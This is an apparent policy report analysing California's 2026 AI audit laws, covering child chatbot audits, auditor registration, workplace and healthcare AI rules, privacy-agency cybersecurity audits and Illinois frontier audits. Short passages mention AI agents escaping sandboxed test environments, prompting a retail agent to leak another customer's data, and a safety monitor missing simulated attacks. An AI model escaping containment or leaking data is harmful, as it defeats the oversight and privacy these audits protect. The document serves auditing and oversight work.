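The company keeps the assessment private and publishes a child safety policy, which only has to describe the safeguards at a "high level". An auditor can ask for the assessment and compare it with the policy. If a test found that the chatbot encouraged disordered eating in 3% of simulated conversations, the auditor would check whether the company had introduced a measure to address the problem and then tested the chatbot again.

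### The compulsory audit

An operator must have its first child safety audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first offers a chatbot to the public, whichever is later. It then needs one every two years. One audit can cover several comparable chatbots, and an audit done for another law counts if its scope is substantially similar.

Until January 1, 2032, the requirement applies only to operators with at least $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. SB 53 uses the same amount to define large frontier developers, so a large developer that lets children use a covered chatbot will normally need an audit. Unlike SB 53, SB 1119 doesn't expressly require operators to count their affiliates' revenue, so a company might try to avoid audits by offering the chatbot through a small subsidiary.

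The threshold exempts many of the companies that specialize in companion chatbots. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, cites an estimate of more than 100 companion chatbot apps in active use worldwide. Few are likely to have revenue of $500 million. The delay protects small companies from the cost of an audit, but a lonely 14-year-old may be at greater risk from a small app designed to keep her attached than from a large developer's homework helper.

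A company that launches a chatbot after 2028 must have it audited before release, which SB 53 doesn't require even for the most powerful models. Because the chatbot will have no history at that stage, the auditor can check that the company has written and tested a crisis protocol, but not that staff have followed it with real users.

A company also needs a new audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children. Since most operators update their models often, this requirement could matter more than the two-year audit cycle. But the company writes the assessment, and it has a strong reason to conclude that the risk hasn't increased, because finding an increase would delay the release until an auditor had finished. SB 1119 also doesn't specify whether to compare the risk before or after new safeguards. An update that gives a chatbot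 a more persuasive voice and a stricter filter might look riskier only if the filter is left out of the comparison.

The audit rule also has a gap, because it defines an operator as someone who allows child users "once age has been determined". A company that gives every user the children's protections, and so never determines anyone's age, could argue that it needs no audit. Legislators are unlikely to have intended this, since such a company knowingly accepts children as users.

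### How the audit uses AB 1405

SB 1119 defines a child safety audit in nearly the same words that AB 1405 uses to define a covered AI audit, so from 2029 only registered AI auditors will be able to conduct child safety audits.

The enacted text contains two versions of the audit section. The first would have applied only if AB 1405 had failed. It would have required auditors to be competent, free of the operator's influence and without a financial interest in the operator. It would also have barred the operator from making any payment depend on the result, and required the lead auditor to certify the results under penalty of perjury. The second version applies if AB 1405 takes effect by January 1, 2027, as expected. It omits these rules because AB 1405 covers much of what they require.

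The official digest at the top of SB 1119 still describes the certification under penalty of perjury, but only the bill's first version contains that provision. AB 1405 requires a signed statement that the audit met its requirements, which is a weaker deterrent against auditors lying.

The first audits are due by the day registration becomes compulsory, so auditors will do most of that work in 2028, before they have to register. It isn't clear that AB 1405's detailed independence rules will bind unregistered firms that year. SB 1119 would still require an "independent third-party auditor", but without the rules in its first version, it barely defines the term. Operators could avoid this problem by choosing firms that register early, since the governor's order directs the state to open the registry by December 1, 2027.

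SB 1119 improves on AB 1405 by giving auditors a right to all the documents they reasonably need. The operator may protect its secrets by making auditors read the documents at its offices or by restricting notes and copies. These restrictions could conflict with AB 1405, which requires auditors to keep for ten years the documents that support their results. An auditor can't keep a failed safety test, for example, if the operator won't allow a copy. The operator must keep its own documents while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterward, so if it withdraws a product quickly, the evidence could disappear before the auditor's ten years are over.

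The right covers documents but not the chatbot's code or a version without safeguards. This is a smaller problem than it would be for an audit under SB 53, because an auditor can see much of what matters from an ordinary account. To test the session limit, an auditor could register as a 15-year-old with no linked parent, keep chatting, and see what happens after 60 minutes. It could then repeat the test in a browser, and use a second chatbot from the same operator to test the daily limit.

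### Who sees the results

The auditor gives its report to the operator. Within 30 business days, the operator must send the Attorney General a summary that covers the safeguards, the operator's testing and internal controls, and any material deviations from the law. A responsible officer attests that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury. The operator must publish a shorter summary within 90 days.

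The Attorney General can get the full report only "for cause", a phrase SB 1119 doesn't define. The company may redact trade secrets and private information. The Attorney General must keep the report confidential but can use it in enforcement.

This is much more than AB 1405 requires, but the audited company writes both summaries. If the company describes a failed crisis protocol as "an area for continued improvement", the Attorney General may not realize there is reason to ask for more.

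Earlier drafts would have required the auditor to submit the report directly to the Attorney General within 90 days, according to the successive digests collected by CalMatters (2026). From 2028, the Attorney General would have published an annual report on the audits. The fiscal analysis describes a version in which the office would also have written rules on auditors' independence and eligibility and given qualified researchers a way to study audit data. The final law keeps only one of the office's proposed tasks, which is to open a public channel for complaints about companion chatbots by January 1, 2028.

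### Penalties and lawsuits

The Attorney General and certain local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a negligent operator's faulty session limit affected 3,000 children, the maximum would be $15 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The number of children affected by a missing audit is less clear. A court might count every child who used the chatbot, or none if the safeguards worked.

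A child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, can also sue if the operator broke the rules on crisis response, default settings, AI notices or the chatbot's behavior. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Families can't sue over a missing audit alone, but they could use a thorough audit report as evidence if a court ordered the company to hand it over. This gives large operators a reason to fix whatever their auditors find. Drafts of the bill would also have allowed punitive damages.

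### Support and opposition

The Senate approved the final bill 39 to 0. According to Lecher, OpenAI supported it, saying it combined "strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools". This endorsement is better evidence of the law's effect on the industry than OpenAI's support for SB 813, because this law places duties on OpenAI itself.

In April, the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill "an important step in the right direction" but opposed it unless legislators amended it. The letter also praised the legislature as the place to settle the issue, in contrast to recent ballot proposals. One of those, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), would have required independent audits of AI companies' child safety measures, with the reports going to the state.

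The arguments over a companion bill, AB 2023, were similar. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2023*, the Chamber's coalition complained that the rules were too prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network said the costs would fall disproportionately on startups. Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, wanted stronger rules, while the Children's Advocacy Institute thought the bill did too little for children. The final version of SB 1119 addresses the startups' complaint about audits by exempting startups from them until 2032, but small operators still have to check ages, assess risks and limit session times.

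### Human review of discipline and dismissal

On September 30, Newsom signed a group of laws on AI at work. The most important for auditors is McNerney's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from July 1, 2027. It covers automated decision systems, meaning software that materially affects people and uses AI, statistics or similar methods to produce a score, classification or recommendation used to assist or replace human judgment.

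Under the chaptered text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer can't rely solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on the system, a human has to corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate it, or finds the system's output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use the output. Employers also can't use these systems to infer an employee's protected status, such as a disability, or to predict who will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

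When an employee loses a job this way, the employer must tell them in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human reviewed the decision, and whom to contact. The employee can then ask for a description of their data that the system used.

An auditor could test compliance with these rules by sampling 40 dismissals in which software had flagged the employee. For each, it would look for a named reviewer, the evidence that person used, and a review date before the dismissal. If one manager corroborated all 40 in a single afternoon, the auditor would have reason to doubt that any real review took place.

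Even a proper review might not catch many errors, because SB 947 lets the reviewer rely on the same data as the software. For example, a warehouse program might recommend firing a packer for handling too few boxes, and the manager might check the scanner log, count the boxes and agree. If the scanner was faulty, both the program and the manager would be wrong, yet the employer would arguably have followed the law. Interviewing the packer would make the review far more likely to find the fault, but SB 947 permits an interview without requiring it.

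The word "primarily" will also cause disputes. An employer could argue that the score was one of several factors, so it owed neither the corroboration nor the notice. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports the Chamber of Commerce's complaint about "overly broad definitions or undefined standards". The complaint has some merit here, though the vagueness may help employers as often as it hurts them.

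SB 947 addresses part of this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an automated system was used in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An employer without records would struggle to prove either. SB 947 doesn't mention outside audits, but it gives large companies a reason to commission them, because they would want to find missing records before a court asked for them.

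The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, or $20,000 if each of the 40 dismissals in the sample broke the law once. Plaintiffs can also seek punitive damages in a lawsuit. Unions can agree to waive the rules if their contract protects workers from management by algorithm. Employers that follow SB 947's notice rules don't have to follow similar rules in other state laws, except the state privacy agency's rules on automated decisions.

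Newsom had vetoed an earlier version of the bill, SB 7, also by McNerney, the year before, and the veto stood in March 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings* (2026) explains that Newsom had objected to making employers warn workers before using such systems, so McNerney replaced the warning with a notice after the decision. The change makes compliance easier, but a worker will usually learn about the software only after it has contributed to a dismissal.

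### Layoffs caused by AI

SB 951 adds to an existing law on mass layoffs. Employers with sites of at least 75 people already have to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more of them within 30 days, closing the site or moving it far away. If AI or other automation is a substantial cause, employers will have to say so at the top of the notice, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). They must also give the number, occupations and locations of the jobs lost to automation, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of system. The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries, with statewide figures every quarter.

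This is much milder than the bill legislators first considered. The Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement's *SB 951* (2026) describes a March version that would have required 90 days' notice and barred employers from discharging the affected workers during that period. GovBuddy's summary, which appears above the enacted text, still describes a 90-day rule.

The employer decides whether AI was a substantial cause, and SB 951 requires no outside check of that decision. An auditor could compare the notice with what managers wrote before the layoff. If managers had budgeted for savings from replacing 60 support staff with a chatbot, but the employer blamed weak sales in the notice, one of the two documents was probably wrong. Companies may well prefer to blame sales to avoid appearing in a public record of jobs lost to AI. The quarterly figures could therefore be too low,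 which would matter because the department must also report to the legislature on AI and hiring by January 1, 2028.

An auditor who checked these notices probably wouldn't have to register under AB 1405, because the control being checked concerns how an employer explains a layoff and isn't implemented "for an AI system or model".

### Limits on surveillance

AB 1883 bans employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognize or predict emotions or to collect neural data, which are measurements of nervous system activity. For example, a call center couldn't use software that listens to its staff and reports who sounds frustrated. The wording in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) is "an individual's emotional state", so the ban may also cover software that rates a customer's mood while monitoring the employee on the same call.

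Under another unclear provision, AB 1883 doesn't prohibit using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". A trucking company could argue that this lets it run a camera that detects when drivers are angry. The better reading is probably that the law allows ordinary safety cameras but not emotion detection, though the punctuation permits either reading.

An auditor could test compliance with AB 1883 by listing the AI monitoring products an employer uses and checking whether emotion detection is off. Many employers may not know whether it is, because vendors often sell emotion detection as one feature in a larger package. The auditor would want the vendor's documentation, the current settings, and a log of who can change them, but AB 1883 doesn't require these records or the audit itself.

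A May draft, described in the California Legislature's *AB 1883 (Bryan)* (2026), would also have banned inferences from how a person walks and restricted facial recognition, but the final version dropped both limits. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $500. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, amendments removed employees' right to sue, though a leftover sentence in the enacted text still refers to an employee recovering the penalty.

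AB 1331 is narrower still. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *AB 1331* (2026) protects employees only in workplace bathrooms. Earlier drafts also covered break rooms and locker rooms, and GovBuddy's summary still describes the law as covering them. Employers generally can't monitor employees in bathrooms and must usually let them leave tracking devices outside. A compulsory security badge is allowed inside if it doesn't record audio or video and has no built-in AI.

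An auditor can check this with little more than a floor plan, a list of cameras and sensors, and the badge's technical specifications. Most of that material has nothing to do with AI, so the check would rarely count as a covered AI audit.

None of the four workplace laws gives anyone outside the employer a routine right to inspect the software. The laws may be "first-in-the-nation," as Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labor federation, described them in the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

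### AI tools in healthcare

A clinical decision support system gives medical staff a recommendation about a patient, such as a warning that someone may be developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Newsom signed two bills about these tools on September 30.

AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association, covers hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use AI. They must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgment when software informs a patient's care, according to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of the July version. According to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment* (2026), written before the signing, the bill would also stop providers from letting AI perform clinical functions reserved for licensed professionals or direct unlicensed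 staff to perform them. Licensing boards, including the Medical Board, would enforce it.

The most useful control to test is the override. Suppose a hospital's software recommends antibiotics and the nurse thinks the alert is mistaken. An auditor can check whether the system lets the nurse question the recommendation, and whether managers treat frequent overrides as poor performance. If the log shows that staff accepted all of the last 400 alerts, the software might be excellent, or staff might have learned that disagreeing gets them into trouble. To find out which, the auditor would have to interview them and compare the alerts with what later happened to the patients.

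SB 503 deals mainly with the companies that make the tools. The governor's office says the law requires developers to take reasonable steps to reduce known or predictable bias. For instance, a tool might miss 10% of sepsis cases among white patients and 20% among Black patients. An auditor could ask when the developer discovered the difference, what it changed, and whether a new test showed a smaller gap. "Reasonable steps" sets no target, so the auditor couldn't easily judge whether narrowing the gap from ten percentage points to six was enough.

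The California Legislature's *SB 503 (Weber Pierson)* (2025) describes an earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, under which developers would have hired an independent auditor from 2030 and published a high-level summary of the results. By September 2025, legislators had replaced this with reports from developers and healthcare providers to the Department of Public Health. According to the California Legislature's analysis of that draft, the department would not have had to inspect, test or evaluate any AI system. The state would have received the companies' accounts of their own work, roughly as it does from frontier developers under SB 53.

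California had already required healthcare providers to label messages about clinical information that generative AI wrote to patients, and to explain how to reach a human. This requirement is much easier to audit than bias or professional judgment, because an auditor can take 100 such messages and count the labels.

### Developers and companies that use AI

SB 53 applies to companies based on the models they train, while most of these laws apply based on how a company uses a model. A frontier developer that sells access to its model isn't normally the operator of a customer's chatbot app, so the customer has to set the session limits under SB 1119. If the developer also runs its own chatbot for the public, it is the operator of that chatbot. The workplace laws cover frontier developers like any other employer because they employ people in California.

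The table lists one control for each law. The last column shows only whether a firm hired to check that control would have to register under AB 1405 from 2029.

| Law | Who has the duty | Control an auditor could test | Outside checking | Covered AI audit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243 | Chatbot operators | Referrals to crisis services | Not required | Yes |
| SB 1119 | Chatbot operators, mainly those that admit children | The one-hour session limit | Required every two years for large operators, and for others from 2032 | Yes |
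| SB 947 | Employers | Human corroboration before a dismissal | Not required, but the burden of proof makes it useful | Usually |
| SB 951 | Employers that make mass layoffs | The process for deciding whether AI was a cause | Not required | Probably not |
| AB 1883 | Employers | Settings that turn off emotion detection | Not required | Yes |
| AB 1331 | Employers | The list of sensors near bathrooms | Not required | Rarely |
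| AB 1979 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Staff's freedom to override a recommendation | Left to licensing boards | Usually |
| SB 503 | Developers of clinical tools | Records of tests for bias and the response to them | Audit clause dropped in 2025 | Probably |

SB 947 and AB 1979 usually cover AI, but some of the software they apply to may be too simple to count as AI. For example, a spreadsheet formula that ranks employees by sales might be an automated decision system, but few people would call it an AI model.

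From 2029, a large frontier developer with a popular chatbot must let an auditor check whether the chatbot flatters teenagers, but it can still decide whether anyone checks its safeguards against biological weapons. One firm could do both audits, which might save the developer money. However, the child safety audit wouldn't satisfy any duty under SB 53, and the auditor would have a right only to the documents it needs for SB 1119.

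### The audit mandates that failed

SB 1119's audit requirement became law, while several other proposed audit requirements did not. AB 2023, Bauer-Kahan's companion bill, would have required annual audits. According to the California Legislature's *AB 2023*, the audits would have started 180 days after the Attorney General adopted rules for them, and the Attorney General could have shared the confidential reports with other agencies, prosecutors and approved researchers. The bill reached the Senate Appropriations Committee in June 2026. SB 1119, which Bauer-Kahan coauthored, enacted the shared proposal but requires half as many audits and gives the state much less to read.

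The broadest proposal was Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018, whose audit requirement for automated decisions could have covered hiring, housing and healthcare. It had not become law by July 2026, and any bill that hadn't passed when the two-year session ended on August 31 has to start again. SB 947 and SB 503 deal with parts of the same subject, but SB 947 relies on a manager's review and SB 503 on the developer's own reasonable steps, instead of an auditor.

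The Assembly privacy committee's staff had blamed such failures on the lack of a framework for auditors. SB 1119 partly supports that explanation, because it passed in the same week as AB 1405 and leaves most of the rules on auditors to that bill. But legislators had also written a complete substitute for those rules in case AB 1405 failed, which suggests they were willing to require audits without a registry. Politics probably mattered at least as much. SB 1119 concerned children, had OpenAI's support, and spared smaller companies until 2032, while AB 1018 would have applied to thousands of businesses that had never thought of themselves as AI companies.

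## The privacy agency's audit and risk assessment rules

Before the 2026 laws, California already required an audit that can cover AI systems. Since January 1, 2026, regulations from the California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's main privacy law, have required many companies to have a yearly cybersecurity audit. The agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) also require companies to assess the privacy risks of certain activities, and they give people rights when software makes important decisions about them.

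Legislative staff wrote in July 2026 that no bill requiring independent AI audits had become law. The privacy agency's rules are consistent with that statement because they are regulations, they concern the security of personal information, and they let a company's own employee do the audit. According to the law firm Goodwin's alert *California’s New Privacy and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), the agency removed the words "artificial intelligence" from earlier drafts, but the final rules "very much impact AI".

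The California Privacy Protection Agency first called for comments in February 2023, and final approval came in September 2025, according to its page *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The formal rulemaking stage alone took ten months, while Newsom's order leaves four months for the IVO criteria.

### Which companies need a cybersecurity audit

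A business needs an audit if it gets at least half of its annual revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if its annual revenue exceeds the privacy law's general threshold (about $26.6 million in 2026, adjusted for inflation) and, in the previous year, it processed either:

- the personal information of at least 250,000 consumers or households
- the sensitive personal information, such as health data, of at least 50,000 consumers.

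"Consumers" here means California residents. The first deadline depends on revenue.

| Annual gross revenue | First period audited | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| Over $100 million in 2026 | 2027 | April 1, 2028 |
| $50 million to $100 million in 2027 | 2028 | April 1, 2029 |
| Under $50 million in 2028 | 2029 | April 1, 2030 |

The regulations define the audit as annual, but their detailed schedule for repeat audits starts only after April 1, 2030. A large company could argue that, after its first report, it does not have to complete another before then. That reading fits poorly with the word "annual", so the company should plan for a second report by April 2029.

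A large frontier developer with a popular chatbot will almost certainly meet these thresholds. Its first cybersecurity report will be due nine months before the deadline for the first child safety audits under SB 1119. The auditor will examine how the company protects customers' data. The same account controls and network defenses often protect the company's models too, but the regulations don't require the auditor to check whether model weights are secure.

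The audit covers hardware and software that the company uses to process personal information, or that can provide access to it. It would not normally cover a sealed environment for testing AI agents if that environment holds no customer data. But there is a good argument for including the environment if agents could get out and reach systems that do hold customer data, as a careful auditor might suspect after July 2026.

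### What the auditor examines

The regulations list 18 components of a cybersecurity program, and the auditor decides which ones apply. The components include multi-factor authentication, encryption, limits on access, software updates, penetration testing (authorized attempts to break in), activity logs, oversight of suppliers, disposal of old data and responses to security incidents.

This gives an auditor much more detail to check against than SB 53's ten subjects, which each developer decides how to address. But there is still no fixed standard for passing, so the auditor has to judge whether the program suits the company's size, complexity and use of data, given the state of the art and the cost.

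The company must give the auditor all the information in its control that the auditor requests as relevant to the audit. It must also make a good-faith effort to disclose every relevant fact, including those the auditor didn't ask about. The auditor can't base a finding mainly on management's word. If the head of security says that former employees lose their access within a day, the auditor has to check the account records for a sample of former employees.

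The report must explain the evidence and criteria behind its findings and describe in detail any gaps that increase the risk to personal information. It must also set out the company's plan and timetable for fixing them. A company can reuse an audit it commissioned for another purpose, such as one based on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, if it adds anything the rules require that the audit left out.

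### What the state receives

The report goes to an executive who is directly responsible for cybersecurity. The privacy agency gets only a certification that the company completed an audit covering a stated period. An executive must sign the certification under penalty of perjury and must also swear that the company did not try to influence the auditor's decisions.

A company whose auditor found 20 serious weaknesses therefore files the same certification as a company whose auditor found none. The agency has general powers to investigate and audit businesses, but the certification doesn't help it decide what to investigate. The oath about influence is more useful because it puts an executive at personal risk for pressuring an auditor, which neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 does.

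### Risk assessments

A business conducts a risk assessment itself. It may consult outsiders, such as experts on bias or consumer groups, but doesn't have to. The duty applies to any business under the privacy law that carries out one of six activities, even if it is too small to need a cybersecurity audit:

- selling or sharing personal information
- processing sensitive personal information, with exceptions for routine employment purposes
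- using automated decision technology for a significant decision
- using automated processing to infer traits such as reliability or health from systematic observation of workers, students or applicants
- making similar inferences from someone's presence in a sensitive location
- processing personal information to train certain technologies, including facial recognition, emotion recognition and automated systems for significant decisions.

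Training a general-purpose chatbot on customers' conversations may qualify even though this list doesn't name it, because the conversations contain sensitive information or because the developer lets customers use the model to make significant decisions. The last item includes technology that a business "permits others to use" for such decisions, but the wording is awkward enough that a developer could dispute this reading.

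The business must weigh the risks to privacy against the benefits to itself, its customers and the public. It must do this before starting the activity, or by December 31, 2027 for activities already under way when the rules took effect. It must review the assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. The stated goal is to restrict or prohibit processing whose risks outweigh its benefits, but the regulations don't expressly forbid a business from going ahead after an unfavorable assessment.

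By April 1, 2028, businesses must tell the agency how many risk assessments they did in 2026 and 2027, for which activities and with what categories of data. An executive must attest to this under penalty of perjury. The agency or the Attorney General can also demand the full reports, which the business must supply within 30 days. The cybersecurity rules contain no such provision, so the state can get a company's own risk assessments more easily than an auditor's report on the company.

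### Automated decisions

From January 1, 2027, a business that uses automated decision technology for a significant decision must tell people beforehand, explain on request how the technology works, and usually let them opt out. Significant decisions are those about finance, housing, education, employment and healthcare, according to the law firm Metaverse Law.

The technology counts only if it replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A system falls outside the rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyzes that output together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every rejection without opening the applications doesn't meet that test.

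A business doesn't have to let applicants opt out of a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The business can also avoid offering opt-outs by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. The hiring exception gives employers a good reason to hire an auditor, because they need evidence that the tool works, but the regulations don't require them to get that evidence from an outsider.

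### A retailer's AI agent

A hypothetical retailer has $300 million in revenue and two million customers in California. Its AI agent answers their questions, looks up their orders and addresses, and issues refunds. The retailer keeps the transcripts and uses them to improve the model. Its first cybersecurity report is due on April 1, 2028.

To also count as a covered AI audit under AB 1405, this audit must examine controls that are "implemented for an AI system or model" and necessary for compliance with state law. The second condition is fairly easy to meet. The audit rules specify what the auditor must examine and don't require controls such as encryption, but the privacy law itself requires reasonable security for personal information. Only some of the retailer's controls meet the first condition.

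| Control | Implemented for the AI system? |
|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication for all staff | No |
| Encryption of the main customer database | No, although the agent reads from it |
| A rule that the agent can open only the current customer's records | Yes |
| Masking card numbers before transcripts are used for training | Yes |
| A log of the agent's searches, with alerts for unusual ones | Yes |
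| A penetration test of the whole network | Only the part aimed at the agent |
| Checks on the company that supplies the model | Probably |

An auditor could hardly skip the controls marked "yes". The regulations expressly cover limits on what an "application" can access, and the agent is an application that can access two million people's addresses. The auditor could test those limits by signing in as one customer and trying to prompt the agent into revealing another customer's order.

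AB 1405 doesn't specify how much of an audit has to concern AI. A firm that writes a test plan for the agent is assessing controls for an AI system, so at least that part of the work fits the definition. The retailer could argue that the audit's purpose is to check its security in general and that the agent is incidental, but an audit can have more than one purpose.

The auditor of the 2028 report won't need to register, because the ban on unregistered auditors starts on January 1, 2029. The second audit covers 2028, but much of the work will take place in the first three months of 2029. Once the ban starts, whether an auditor must register depends on AB 1405's saving clause.

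### The saving clause

Under section 11549.86, AB 1405 may not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect the conduct of" an audit that an earlier statute or regulation requires. The cybersecurity rules took effect in 2026, so they count as earlier whether the cutoff falls in 2027 or 2029.

Read literally, the clause exempts the retailer's auditor, because a ban on unregistered auditors affects the conduct of an audit by limiting who can do it. Under a narrower reading, auditors still have to register, and the clause only stops companies from using the new registry as an excuse to postpone other audits.

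The clause's history favors the narrower reading. In July 2025 the Senate Committee on Governmental Organization explained that the clause would ensure the bill "will not impede any statutory requirements for AI audits" before January 1, 2027. The clause would have expired that day, when enrollment in the registry was to become compulsory. Nothing suggests that legislators had cybersecurity audits in mind, and the bill's definition at the time was too narrow to include them. The August 2026 rewrite created both the overlap and the apparent exemption by widening the definition and removing the expiry date.

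The literal reading is still the better one. Legislators could have kept the expiry date and moved it to 2029, but CalMatters' copy of the final text has no expiry date. The narrower reading is also awkward because the privacy agency lets companies use internal auditors, who could hardly meet AB 1405's independence rules. If AB 1405 applied in full, the retailer might have to replace an internal auditor whom the agency's rules allow, which would "affect the conduct" of the audit.

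Even on the literal reading, the exemption covers only the audit that the regulations require. The retailer might also pay the firm to check whether its hiring tool qualifies for the exception to opt-outs, or whether its risk assessment for the tool meets the regulations. Both checks are voluntary. If the tool uses AI, they would normally be covered AI audits, and the firm would have to register. An outsider who only helps the retailer write its risk assessment probably isn't conducting an audit.

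Other audits may fall closer to the cutoff. *Regulations Update* (Laird, 2026) lists data broker audits among the privacy agency's early rulemaking topics. The state's Delete Act requires those audits starting in 2028, which is between the two possible effective dates. If a broker uses AI to match deletion requests to its files, its auditor could reasonably dispute whether the clause applies.

Neither state agency appears to have published a view on the overlap. The privacy agency planned to publish its guides and checklists on cybersecurity audits in spring 2026, before the August rewrite of AB 1405. Metaverse Law warned AI developers that the privacy rules could apply to them, but that was before AB 1405 passed. Another law firm's summary, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, describes AB 1405 as covering those who offer or conduct "AI audits",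 which is broader than the law's definition.

Oakland Privacy came closest to offering an interpretation, in a letter that the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted in July 2025. The group expected the registry to help companies find qualified auditors for the privacy agency's risk assessments. Companies don't need an auditor for those assessments, though a directory would be a sensible way to find one.

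The Government Operations Agency could settle the question by regulation. Until it does, a firm that audits companies with AI systems would be wise to register, even though the fee may be high, because it would otherwise be relying on an untested interpretation of one sentence.

### Two sets of independence rules

A registered firm that does both kinds of work will have to keep track of two sets of rules.

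| | Cybersecurity audit | Covered AI audit under AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Allowed, with conditions | Unclear, but hard to reconcile with independence from the auditee |
| Financial ties | No specific rule | No interest that would reasonably be expected to impair independence, apart from a reasonable fee |
| Reviewing one's own work | Banned, including advice on the security program | Banned if the auditor materially designed, built or ran what it reviews |
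| Former employees of the company | No waiting period | 12 months if they had material responsibility for the subject |
| Seeking a job with the company | No specific rule | Banned during the audit |
| Access to information | Company must provide what the auditor requests | No right of access |
| Keeping records | Five years, for company and auditor | Ten years, for the auditor |

If a business uses internal auditors, the most senior one must report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity. Such an executive must also set that auditor's pay and conduct any performance review. This stops the head of security from punishing the auditor for an unfavorable report, but it offers little protection if the chief executive wants a favorable one.

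AB 1405 has stricter rules on money and jobs than the privacy agency, whose rules are stricter on evidence and advice. The rules on advice could conflict, because AB 1405 requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency. Under the privacy agency's rules, an auditor must not, for example, make recommendations on a company's cybersecurity program, except as part of "articulating audit findings".

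If the auditor finds that the retailer's agent can open any customer's record, it can report that the agent needs narrower access, because that mostly restates the finding. But if the audit firm then designs the new access system, it can't audit that system the following year under either set of rules. A detailed recommendation that stops short of a design is harder to judge. The auditor's safest course is to describe the gap precisely and leave the repair to the retailer, which has to include its own plan in the cybersecurity report anyway.

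## Outside audits under Illinois, New York and federal commitments

In July 2026, two months before California enacted its auditor laws, Illinois adopted the yearly audit requirement that California legislators had dropped from SB 53. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from January 1, 2028. MLex (2026) accurately described it as the first state law to require audits of large frontier developers. DLA Piper (2026) called it the only AI law in the country with a third-party audit requirement, which overlooks New York City's older law on hiring software.

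Illinois copied much of SB 53 almost word for word, including the 10^26 threshold, the $500 million revenue test and the ten subjects of a frontier AI framework. The two laws therefore cover nearly the same companies, and a developer can publish one framework for both states. A company whose revenue first passes $500 million in 2028 becomes a large frontier developer on January 1, 2029, and the audit requirement applies 90 days later.

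| | Illinois SB 315 | California in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of frontier safety duties | Every year, from 2028 | Voluntary |
| Who judges the auditor's competence | The developer, under a general standard in the law | Nobody for registered auditors, a state agency for IVOs |
| Access to the company's materials | Everything reasonably necessary | No right of access under AB 1405 |
| Who sees the report | The public and the state, with redactions | The audited company |
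| Maximum penalty for having no audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the framework | The same | $1 million per violation |

Unlike California, which registers auditors, Illinois registers developers. From January 1, 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois emergency management agency and pay a share of the program's costs. Cooley (2026) compares this arrangement to New York's.

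### What the Illinois auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of SB 315, which requires companies to follow and update their frameworks, report on new models, summarize the risks of internal use and avoid misleading statements. In the earlier example, a company released a model although its monitor caught 91% of simulated attacks instead of the promised 95%. An Illinois auditor would have to report any such material deviation and explain the reasons for it. As in California, the auditor would have no legal standard for calling 95% too low.

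Illinois's compulsory audit doesn't cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the law. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to have a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred. That wording is clearer than SB 53's undefined "discovery", and an outside check of the dates would be useful. The auditor may still find some problems with how a company handles incidents, since the framework must describe how it identifies and responds to them.

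The report must assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has given the senior staff responsible for compliance enough power. SB 1047 would have required much the same.

The first audits under SB 315 may have little conduct to examine, because developers must start following a framework on January 1, 2028, the same day the audit duty begins. But the law sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could hire its auditor in January and receive the report in December, which would give the auditor most of a year's conduct to examine.

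### The auditor's qualifications and independence

CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that while the bill was before the Illinois Senate, the chamber's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that nothing in it would stop a next-door neighbor from being the auditor. Legislators then required the auditor to follow generally accepted auditing standards and have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models. A firm could arguably meet that test even if those experts have since left. The clause dropped from SB 53 was stricter because it required a technical expert on the audit team.

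No Illinois agency approves auditors. The Attorney General could object only after the audit, by arguing that an audit by an unqualified firm doesn't meet the law's requirements. California will have a way to identify competent auditors but doesn't require frontier developers to hire one. The two systems could complement each other, because designation as an IVO in California would be good evidence of competence in Illinois.

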